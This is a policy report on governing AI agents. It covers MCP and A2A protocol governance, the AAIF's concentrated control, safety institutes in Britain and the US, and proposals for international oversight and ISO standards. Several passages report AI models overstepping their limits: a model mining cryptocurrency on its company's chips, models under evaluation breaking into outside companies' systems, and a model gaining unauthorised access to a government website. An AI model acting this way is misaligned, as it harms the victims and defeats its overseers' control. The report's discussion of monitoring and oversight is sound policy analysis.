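Without a common format, that connector works for only one assistant and one calendar. It has to use the calendar company's login method and labels, such as "start" or "from" for the beginning of a period. A second assistant needs another connector for the same calendar. For *m* assistants and *n* tools, programmers may have to write *m* × *n* connectors, or 300 for six assistants and 50 tools. If every assistant and tool supports the same format, they need to write only *m* + *n* implementations of it, or 56. Anthropic gave this saving as the reason for MCP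 in its November 2024 announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*.

With MCP, the calendar company runs a small program called an MCP server. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Willison, 2024) describes how the server presents a list of tools that the model can then call. The assistant's software requests the list and receives an entry such as "find_events", with a description and the inputs the tool needs. It adds the entry to the text the model works from. The model generates a request for "find_events" with Thursday's date, which the software sends to the server. The server returns the day's events, the software adds them to the text, and the model writes the answer. Any other assistant that supports MCP can use the same server.

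In the latest version of the protocol, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog announced on 28 July, the application sends the server a short message containing the protocol version, the application's name, the instruction "tools/call", the tool's name and the inputs. Earlier versions required an opening exchange before the first request. Now each message contains everything the server needs, so a busy company can spread requests over many machines. If a tool requires confirmation, for example before it deletes data, the server returns a notice and the application sends the request again with the user's reply.

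Agent2Agent (A2A) does a similar job for agents that pass work to one another. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. A traveller's agent could read an airline's card, ask the airline's agent to change a booking and receive the result. Since March 2026, cards can carry a digital signature that lets the reader check who issued them. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant with other companies' apps. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and IBM merged a competing protocol into it that August.

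### From Anthropic's project to a foundation

Two Anthropic employees, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, created MCP. OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, began supporting it in March 2025, four months after its release. Google and Microsoft also added it to their products, though no law required any of the three companies to adopt it. Each new assistant that supported MCP gave tool owners more reason to run a server, and each new server made those assistants more useful. The same network effect helped TCP/IP spread, but a safety test does not produce it.

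In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The AAIF is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects (software whose code anyone may use and modify). A2A, which already belonged to the Linux Foundation, moved to the AAIF in August 2026, its backers told Axios (*Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). The move brought the two main agent protocols under one organisation.

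MCP has grown very quickly, although most of the figures come from organisations that promote it. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the Python and TypeScript development kits, which are ready-made code for adding MCP to a program. By July 2026, the main kits covered four programming languages and had almost 500 million downloads a month. Download counts don't show how many people use MCP, because a company's systems may download the same kit every time they rebuild a program.

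Tool calls are a better measure of use. According to ITmedia's *「MCPの知識を証明する」認定資格がスタート、エンジニアに問われる“5つの領域”* (2026), ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, about 15 months after MCP's release. They note that the internet took about two decades to reach a comparable number of connected computers.

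### Who controls MCP?

MCP is open in that anyone can read the specification, build a product with it and join the public discussion. But when Bucknall and colleagues examined the charters and rules of MCP and the AAIF in 2026, they found that a few companies and their employees hold nearly all the decision-making power.

The AAIF sells membership in tiers. Its eight platinum members are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The charter allows no more than eight, and these have been the platinum members since the launch. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page lists platinum membership at $350,000 but marks it "Not Available". Gold membership costs $200,000, and silver costs between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on the number of employees. These prices are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Approved non-profits,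 universities and government bodies can join free as associates, without a vote.

Each platinum member of the Agentic AI Foundation appoints one person to the governing board, which controls the budget and reviews proposals for new projects. The gold members together elect one more board member. Each platinum member also appoints one person to the technical committee, which has no other members. An Anthropic employee chairs the committee and a Microsoft employee is co-chair, according to the foundation's website.

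Bucknall and colleagues compared these rules with those of two other Linux Foundation bodies. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts software for running programs across many servers, and the PyTorch Foundation hosts a popular toolkit for building AI models.

| Who gets seats on the governing board | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum members | One each, for at most eight members | One each, with no cap on members | One each, with no cap on members |
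| Gold members | One in total | One for every five members, up to three | One for every three members |
| Silver members | None | One for every ten members, up to three | One for every ten members, up to three |
| Others | None | The chairs of two technical bodies, and two programmers elected from its projects | One associate member, and one member of its technical council |

At its launch, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) had 18 gold and 23 silver members, which together held one board seat. They would have held five under the CNCF's rules and eight under PyTorch's. The foundation has since grown to 247 members (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, August 2026), but the eight platinum companies still hold eight of the nine board seats.

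For its first three years, the AAIF also gives a veto to platinum members that have contributed projects, which Bucknall and colleagues identify as Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. Any one of them can block an amendment to the charter, a new policy, a new project or an increase in the number of platinum members. The study found no equivalent in the other two foundations. It notes that the CNCF's charter lists neutrality as a value and rejects "pay-to-play" decisions, whereas the AAIF's has no section on values and no policy on conflicts of interest.

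The project's own maintainers, not the foundation's board, write the MCP specification, and the donation left their rules unchanged. The Model Context Protocol governance page describes the two lead maintainers as the final decision-makers, using the open-source term "Benevolent Dictator for Life". They can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the six core maintainers who vote on changes to the protocol. Lead maintainers serve for life, and when one leaves, those who remain choose the successor. Only lead maintainers can propose changes to these rules.

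Both current lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. Spahr-Summers, the other inventor, is now a lead maintainer emeritus. Delimarsky was promoted in April 2026, when an AWS engineer also joined the core maintainers, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. Under MCP's rules, seats belong to individuals, not their employers, much as the IETF treats its participants. But Bucknall and colleagues found that every lead and core maintainer worked for one of the eight platinum companies. A lead maintainer also chairs the foundation's technical committee, and Nick Cooper of OpenAI, a core maintainer, is on its governing board.

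An IETF participant who dislikes the leadership can wait for terms to end, enter the random draw for the committee that fills the posts, or sign a petition to remove a leader. A contributor to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has none of these options. Proposing new text is also harder for a newcomer to MCP. Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, but MCP's contributor rules allow only recognised members to submit changes directly to the specification. Becoming a member takes two to three months of contributions and the support of existing members or a senior maintainer.

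Bucknall and colleagues worry that lead maintainers could steer MCP towards their employer's models, or block a feature that would help a competitor, but do not accuse anyone of doing so. They don't want MCP to copy the IETF exactly, and they acknowledge that the IETF's few thousand participants are not representative of the internet's billions of users either.

### Does a small group make MCP faster and safer?

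The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) deliberately keep their core group small. An earlier version of the protocol's rules said this would preserve a "coherent technical vision while the project scales". A small group can also agree on a security measure without negotiating with hundreds of companies, and Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated control might be beneficial or even necessary for security.

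Some evidence suggests that the arrangement works quickly. On 26 January 2026, seven weeks after the AAIF's launch, MCP gained an extension that lets tools display charts and forms inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together from two existing projects. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, credits the neutral foundation with making this cooperation possible. He is an AWS employee who chairs the AAIF's board, so he has an interest in presenting the foundation favorably. But he also points to some real openness, since anyone can watch recordings of technical committee meetings and all members can join the working groups.

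The security record is less encouraging. MCP originally relied on a method that lets an application register itself with a server it has not used before. Many server owners lacked the expertise to set this up correctly. In one study that Bucknall and colleagues cite, 96.6% of the tested servers had a flaw in their setup, such as one that let an attacker intercept the codes that grant access. The maintainers adopted a different method in November 2025 and formally advised against the old one in July 2026. The old method still works because removing it immediately would cut off applications that depend on it. Although the maintainers could change the specification within months, they had no way to update the thousands of servers run by other people.

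In April 2026 OX Security reported another problem. MCP's official development kits took a command from an application's settings and passed it to the computer's operating system without checking it, so an attacker who could alter the settings could run any program. Anthropic replied that this was not a flaw in MCP, which assumes the settings are trustworthy, and that application developers should add their own safeguards. One proposed fix, to start only verified servers, would have stopped every existing server of this type from starting until its owner did extra work. Anthropic's decision against it may have been reasonable, but it shows that a small group with the power to impose a security measure may still choose not to.

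Bucknall and colleagues also reply that nothing commits the leaders to share power once MCP has matured. The three-year veto will expire, but the lifetime appointments and the cap on platinum members have no end date. Critics are free to copy the specification and develop a rival version, but they would struggle to attract users because most companies that might back a rival already support MCP. People who have never contributed to MCP may also have a legitimate interest in how it is run, especially if it becomes what Anthropic's product chief called "critical infrastructure for AI".

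The need for speed is a fair reason to have few decision-makers, but it doesn't justify making them impossible to remove. PyTorch has a similar leader, whom a large majority of its core maintainers can vote to remove. Adopting this rule would not slow MCP's everyday decisions. MCP would also have to protect its core maintainers from dismissal, because its lead maintainers could now remove anyone who planned to vote against them.

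### What are the other bodies working on?

Several other organisations are working on agents and on AI companies' use of the web. Their projects overlap less than their names suggest, according to *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026), which compares work at the IETF with work at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that maintains web page standards.

| Body | What it is trying to standardise | Status in late 2026 |
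|---|---|---|
| IETF, AI Preferences group | How publishers state whether AI companies may use their pages, for example in training | Still in development |
| IETF, Web Bot Auth group | How an automated visitor proves its identity to a website | Still in development |
| W3C community groups | How web pages offer tools to agents, and how agents find one another | Drafts, which are not formal W3C standards |
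| US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Identity, permissions and security for agents | A concept paper and a request for comments |
| Agent Name Service, Linux Foundation | Names for agents, based on internet domain names | Working code and a first steering committee |

The AI Preferences group has caused the most public argument. Its signals would let publishers say no to AI training, either in robots.txt, a file in which website owners already list pages that automated visitors should avoid, or in the information a server sends with each page. Flanagan stresses that the group is not trying to enforce these preferences or check whether AI companies respect them, so a company could ignore a publisher's refusal.

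In *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*, the EFF's criticism of both groups, Noble (2026) warns that the signals might become legally binding in some countries. She accepts that publishers may lose visitors to AI summaries. But she objects that websites could use Web Bot Auth's identity checks to block all bots except those on an approved list, and charge for a place on the list. Journalists and makers of accessibility tools might then lose access too. The IETF can't settle this dispute on technical grounds alone, because publishers and researchers disagree about who should control public web pages.

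NIST, a US government agency, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to promote trusted use of agents and to cement what it calls "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". It hasn't tried to replace the industry's protocols. Bucknall and colleagues say NIST works with industry groups, which they see as recognition that important standards can come from outside official bodies. They expect governments that rely solely on traditional procedures to fall behind.

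The Agent Name Service is the closest of these projects to the work of ICANN and the domain registries. An operator first proves that it controls a domain name, according to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*. Each version of its agent then gets a name under that domain, a certificate and an entry in a public log. A company that receives a request from an agent can check that the agent is registered, that nobody has revoked its registration and that it holds the right cryptographic key.

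Three of the five people on its first steering committee work for GoDaddy, which sells domain names and would probably benefit if every agent needed a domain name. Elections must take place within a year, after which no company may hold half or more of the seats. The service needs no new root zone because it uses the existing domain name system.

### Identity, permission and accountability

All these projects govern how agents connect, identify themselves or get permission. If a company lets an outside agent search its software for security flaws, the Agent Name Service can confirm who operates the agent, and MCP can carry its requests in a format that the company's tools accept. Neither determines whether the developer should have trained or released the underlying model. They also don't show whether the model can turn a flaw into an attack, because a more capable model can send the same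 messages.

Justin Philip Flores argues in CircleID's *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing* that identity and logging standards could still help people find out who was responsible for harm. He compares two incidents. At Alibaba, an experimental model began using the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency, and an ordinary firewall detected the unusual traffic. At Anthropic, models under evaluation broke into the systems of three outside companies, the first in April 2026. Anthropic had the records on its own servers but did not discover the break-ins until late July.

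Flores wants AI services to adopt rules like those for email, where receivers can verify the sender's domain, share information about its reputation and reject suspicious messages. A few large email providers made such checks a condition of reaching their users, and senders complied. He suggests that governments apply similar pressure by requiring the checks for AI services that they buy or that children can use. Flores has submitted a proposal for such a protocol to the IETF, so he has a direct interest in the idea.

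His examples support monitoring more than they support a new logging format. Anthropic already had logs, but nobody read them for three months. A standard could make records easier for an outside investigator to compare, if someone had the duty and the right to inspect them. Identity checks can help a bank trace an agent that logged in normally and then misused its access, but not one that broke in, because it bypassed the login.

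Companies that run tools could, in principle, demand more than an agent's identity. If banks and cloud providers admitted only agents whose models had passed a particular safety test, a developer that skipped the test would lose business. Browser makers put similar pressure on website owners when they began warning visitors about unencrypted sites. MCP or A2A could carry a certificate showing that a model had passed, but another body would have to design the test and get access to the models. The requirement would also have little effect on a model that a company used only on its own systems.

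## Could AI safety institutes become the steward?

AI safety institutes could maintain common methods for testing frontier models, since they employ people who do this work and they have no models of their own to sell. They would have more difficulty applying those methods, because companies give them access voluntarily and governments can interrupt it. In September 2026, for example, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's institute until American officials had reviewed them.

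### The British and American institutes

The British government created the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test advanced models, usually before release, and study their risks. Britain has no major AI developer, so the institute depends on foreign companies for most of the models it tests. Even so, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August that it was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety*.

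Its American counterpart began in November 2023, when the Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute within NIST, the US standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its revised mandate is to help companies develop voluntary security standards, make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for abilities that could threaten national security. CAISI also examines foreign systems for back doors and other hidden behaviour.

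An executive order in late September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) |
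|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | About £66 million, before new money in the 2026 Budget | $10 million, plus about $5 million this year from a loan |
| Staff | More than three times the US centre's | Less than a third of the UK institute's |
| Leadership | Henry de Zoete, director | An acting director, who also heads NIST |
| How it gets unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
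| Can it require access? | No | No |
| Can it stop a release? | No | No |

The British figure comes from Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece that calls the institute the world's best-funded agency of its kind. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* is the source for the staff comparison and the details of the American loan of $10 million over two years. The funding gap is about to grow. Britain's 2026 Budget gave the institute another £120 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the institute's work includes developing technical standards. In the United States, a bill before the House would raise the centre's funding to $20 million.

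The American agreements give fairly deep access on paper. When CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing happens in classified facilities. But the agreements let companies decide whether to act on the results, and CAISI described the resulting changes as "voluntary product improvements".

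### Who can stop a release?

The US government has held back frontier models, but its testing centre did not make the decisions. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and that the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the model went offline, but its evaluations apparently had little effect. The outcome depended on a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

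Congress could give the centre a firmer position. The bill that would raise its funding would also write its present duties into law, making the centre harder for a hostile administration to abolish. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private auditors. Frontier companies would have to hire one of these auditors, though they could ignore its recommendations. The centre would start to resemble a regulator because companies would be legally required to deal with its auditors.

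Britain has no comparable draft. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported in September that the country still lacked a comprehensive AI law and that the government had rejected a "kill switch", a power to turn off a model in an emergency. Narayan has repeatedly said that ministers will legislate if they need to. He set out new plans in October. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* quoted Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, as saying the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

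### Why developers listen anyway

The institutes wouldn't need legal power to become the steward, since the IETF has none. They would need people to follow their work for other reasons, and the British institute, AISI, has had some success with this. Developers publish a system card or model card with each major model, describing its abilities and risks. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. Neither lists any from the American centre, though this may understate the centre's contribution, since some of its work is classified.

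A company has a selfish reason to accept this kind of help. If the institute finds a way round a model's safeguards before release, the company can fix the weakness before a criminal exploits it, and it gets skilled testing for free. In terms of the earlier example of the five developers, the company itself receives much of the benefit of the test. But if the institute found that the model was too dangerous to sell, the company would bear the cost of a delay while the public and its competitors shared the benefit. The cards are good evidence that companies will accept corrections, but they provide little evidence about whether a company would cancel a release on an institute's advice.

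The institute also has influence inside the British government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has doubled as the prime minister's AI adviser, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer suggests that these links help the institute shape regulators' work, though it isn't a regulator itself.

A steward of test methods would have plenty to do. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote a paper on evaluating AI agents, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. Older tests check only whether the agent booked the right flight, so they miss serious mistakes made along the way. An evaluator can find those mistakes only by examining every step.

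Long tasks also make results from different testers hard to compare. Suppose two institutes give the same model a simulated break-in that takes 30 steps, each of which it must complete to reach the next. If the model succeeds at any one step with probability *q*, and the steps are independent, it finishes the whole attack with probability

*q*^30.

One institute gives the model slightly better software tools, so the model succeeds at 98% of steps there and 95% at the other. Its chance of completing the attack is about 55% at the first institute and 21% at the second. A minister who saw only the final figures might think the institutes had tested different models. The institutes could avoid this confusion by agreeing on the tools, the time allowed and how to report partial progress, and they could do so in public without learning any company secrets.

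### Access that depends on Washington

The British institute's agreements worked well until the White House took an interest in them. In a September letter to a parliamentary committee, de Zoete acknowledged that AISI had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, but said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an unnamed American official saying this was the policy for every new frontier model because the companies are American. The aim was to secure US systems first. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg,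 according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, wrote that Anthropic had now declined twice in a month to submit a model.

On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models again. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his announcement doesn't establish how much access the institute has recovered, though IT Pro took it to cover major American models in general. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that the government had spent weeks working with Washington and the companies to retain access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that when reporters asked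 whether the access would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The American request had a reasonable purpose. A model that can break into computer networks might help an attacker, and a government may want to repair its own systems before the model is shared more widely. But the request made an institute with years of experience and good relations with developers wait for another government's permission. Network operators don't need the US government's approval to read an IETF specification, and anyone could look up the root zone even when that government supervised ICANN.

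Britain depends on AI companies for more than testing. In the same spending package as the institute's £120 million, the Treasury announced a separate laboratory for AI and biological threats, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in free use of AI models. This contribution gives the government another reason to stay on good terms with companies whose products it tests, though it doesn't buy them a favourable evaluation.

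### Independence from the government

The American centre has better access to its own country's companies but less protection from politics. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer reported that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

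Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) reported on 8 November that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two anonymous former government officials. Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right, since an office can gain influence within a government while losing trust outside it.

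Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter, which justifies secrecy and leaves privacy, consumer protection and civil rights in the background. The Director of National Intelligence leads the president's new Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to recommend a federal response to AI risks. Some secrecy is unavoidable when testers study how a model might help someone make a weapon. But the testing centre has stopped publishing any of its assessments, and it can't do the public part of a steward's job if outsiders can't read its work.

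The centre's purpose is also unclear if companies choose their own evaluators. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, raised this problem after OpenAI and Anthropic began promoting independent testing firms. One answer is that a government tester can use classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers that a private firm lacks. That is a good reason to have a national laboratory, but it gives other countries little reason to adopt the laboratory's methods.

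### The 2024 plan for institutes to write standards

Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety*, proposed that the institutes supply the expertise for international standards because they employ technical specialists, already work with one another across borders, and can bring together companies and researchers in their own countries. She also thought that belonging to a government would give them credibility.

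Fort did not want the institutes to replace existing standards bodies. She described three groups of countries in which they could work, each suited to different standards. She judged the groups by how fast they could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept their standards, and how much expertise they could draw on.

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
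|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, UK, EU and Japan | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The broad membership of the ISO and IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work inside |

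The ratings are Fort's own judgements, but the trade-off behind them is plausible. A small group of similar countries can agree quickly on how much risk is acceptable, but excluded countries may see no reason to accept its decision. Incident plans suit the United States and China because each can promise to warn the other about an emergency without revealing how its models work.

The institutes have made modest progress on standards since then. Fort noted in 2024 that they had done fairly little standards work, although the American one had an official duty to encourage it. CAISI's 2025 mandate kept a role in voluntary standards, NIST has begun work on standards for agents, and Britain's new funding includes technical standards, but these are national efforts. In September 2026 political leaders were still asking governments to develop common standards for frontier AI, which suggests that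 the institutes had not yet produced a widely accepted set.

The American centre's recent history also weakens Fort's argument about credibility. The centre's link to the government helped while other countries saw the government as a fair partner in safety work. Once a White House can dismiss the director, stop publication and decide which allies may test a model, that link gives other countries a reason to doubt the centre.

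### A new world body or a network?

The Seoul summit in May 2024 proposed an international network of safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco that November, and its members included the United States but not China. Two years later, the main dispute is whether governments should build on such a network or create a new institution above it.

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made the most prominent case for a new institution in the call for control of frontier AI they launched on 21 September 2026. They propose common standards and ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

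News reports on 22 September described a joint statement by 21 countries and the European Union, which appears to be the same call. The Dutch government published the call that day, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The sentences that Karadeglija (2026) quotes from the joint statement in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI as Yoshua Bengio addresses* match the Finnish text. The count also matches, since the call's first 22 signatories were the leaders of 21 countries and the president of the European Commission.

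Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). IAEA inspectors can visit nuclear sites and account for the material there because states have agreed to let them in. A body with similar rights over AI companies could solve the British institute's access problem. It would be closer to a regulator than to the IETF, because companies would grant access under an obligation their governments had accepted. So far the proposal is only an outline. It creates no agency and does not specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models, seek UN-backed* (2026) points out.

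Komaitis supports the call for independent testing, common standards and incident reporting, which he regards as essential, but he thinks the new institution "deserves more thought". He would first build expertise in many countries and then connect it, a model he takes from internet security. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted large parts of the internet, and the response was fragmented. The CERT Coordination Center was set up afterwards to help with such emergencies, but it never became a world authority. Other networks, industries and countries formed their own response teams. In 1990 some of these created the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), through which government, commercial and academic teams still exchange information.

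For AI, this would mean national or regional institutes that each test models for local conditions and share their methods. Komaitis gives the example of a researcher in Nairobi who notices a problem with a local language or a public service that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. An evaluation in London should be comparable with one in Nairobi, and other institutes should be able to repeat a test developed in Singapore. The network would therefore need common standards, safe ways to share sensitive information, and accreditation to show which institutes can be trusted with frontier systems.

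The Atlantic Council published a similar argument in July 2026, also using the internet as its analogy. It proposes a federation of institutes with a common vocabulary for reporting failures, and warns that methods from a few rich countries may not capture how AI performs elsewhere. But its agenda is much wider, covering privacy, data governance and the authenticity of online content as well as model testing. That breadth fits the internet comparison poorly, because the IETF and ICANN each kept to a narrow job, which made it easier for people who disagreed about much else to accept their work.

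### Would either plan get past the companies?

The FIRST precedent fits AI less well because AI institutes depend on developers for access to unreleased models. Komaitis partly acknowledges this when he says that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. A response team at a university in 1990 could examine the university's own infected computers without a distant company's consent, and what it learned was useful to every other team with similar machines. An AI institute in Nairobi has no such control over an unreleased American model. If the developer refuses access to everyone, ten institutes will know no more about that model than one. Komaitis lists controlled access among the network's requirements, but somebody would still have to persuade or compel the companies to grant it.

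*Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr to compel AI companies to accept safety testing and independent audits. Countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the EU would make both a condition of access to their combined markets. A company might ignore one small country, but it would be more reluctant to lose customers in all of them. The threat could work with either plan, since the countries could accept results from a network of institutes or from a new world body.

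It could also subject a company to conflicting government demands. Japan and the EU might require a test in their own laboratories before they allow sales, while Washington tells the company not to send the model abroad until American officials have finished with it. The company would have to wait, and if Washington never gave permission, it would lose the foreign market and customers there would lose the model. The September request to OpenAI and Anthropic makes this more than a theoretical worry.

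The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories to the Finnish and Norwegian call. The list has since grown, and Komaitis counts leaders from more than 30 countries. But on 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A world body would have no right to inspect the companies that build most of the leading Western models unless the United States joined, or to inspect Chinese developers unless China did.

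The main practical advantage of a network is that it can start without the United States or China. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has given some support to both plans. According to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), he welcomed the call, urged states to build on existing mechanisms while exploring a new institution, and invited safety institutes to work with the UN's scientific panel on AI. But a network doesn't remove the rivalry between the two largest AI powers. The American centre's mandate includes looking for back doors in adversaries' models, so Chinese developers are unlikely to volunteer their unreleased models for inspection.

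AI safety institutes can do some useful work without anyone's permission. An institute can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it on its own machines, or buy an ordinary account and check how a released American model answers medical questions in Swahili. These tests come too late to prevent a release, and an ordinary account gives only the most limited access. But any institute can run them, and any other can repeat them with the same prompts and scoring rules.

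FIRST is most useful as a precedent after something has gone wrong. When an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government website, the Australians had their own server's records, just as a university in 1988 had its infected computers. Teams in different countries could compare such records and recognise a pattern that no single victim would see. Britain is already moving in this direction, with £40 million in the 2026 Budget for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents. The government is also considering a reporting system for serious incidents and near misses, but Polo cautions that it might bind only the victims, such as operators of essential services, and not AI companies. Investigators could then work out what an agent did on a victim's machines, but would still have to ask the developer for the logs that might explain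 why.

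## Could ISO and other formal standards bodies become the steward?

Formal standards bodies could maintain rules for how AI companies manage risk, and they have already published some. They are much less suited to maintaining tests for the newest models, because a standard can take three years or more to write and most developers have little reason to follow it without a law such as the EU's AI Act.

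### From proposal to published standard

Most international AI standards come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a committee that ISO and IEC set up in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI for Britain and ANSI for the United States, and each has one vote. Roberts and Ziosi counted 45 participating members and 25 observers. ANSI runs the secretariat. In 2024 the five main working groups had leaders from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024).

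If BSI wanted an international standard for reporting how often AI agents exceed their permissions, its proposal would go through the stages below. ISO/IEC (2026) gives the rules for starting a project, and ISO describes the later votes.

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote on whether to start, usually over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and experts from at least five of them |
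| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee | National bodies comment on one or more drafts | Consensus on the technical content |
| Enquiry | All ISO members can comment and vote over three months | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All ISO members can cast a final yes-or-no vote over two months | The same as for the enquiry |

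The experts in a working group act as individuals, much like IETF participants, but countries make the final decisions by counting votes. Say 40 participating members vote on BSI's draft, 30 for and 10 against. The 75% in favor meets the first condition. If 20 other countries also vote and six of them oppose the draft, 16 of the 60 votes, or about 27%, are against, and the draft goes back to the committee. Countries that took no part in the drafting can therefore stop a standard that most of the participants support.

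ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though they can grant one extension of up to a year. Committees typically revise a standard every five years, as Fort notes, but can start sooner.

SC 42 took 38 months to produce ISO/IEC 42001, its standard for managing AI. The committee approved the project in October 2020, and the standard came out in December 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that time.

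### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, which covers how an organisation runs its work, not what its products can do. India has adopted it word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

To conform to the standard, a developer preparing to release a model that is good at finding software flaws must have a written AI policy and named roles responsible for carrying it out. It must assess how the model's use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and societies, and decide how to deal with the risks. Management must approve the plan and accept any remaining risk. The company must then audit itself at planned intervals and correct what goes wrong.

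An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping event logs while a system is in use and recording where its data came from. The company has to compare its measures with this list, but it may design its own controls and may leave out a listed one if it justifies the omission in writing.

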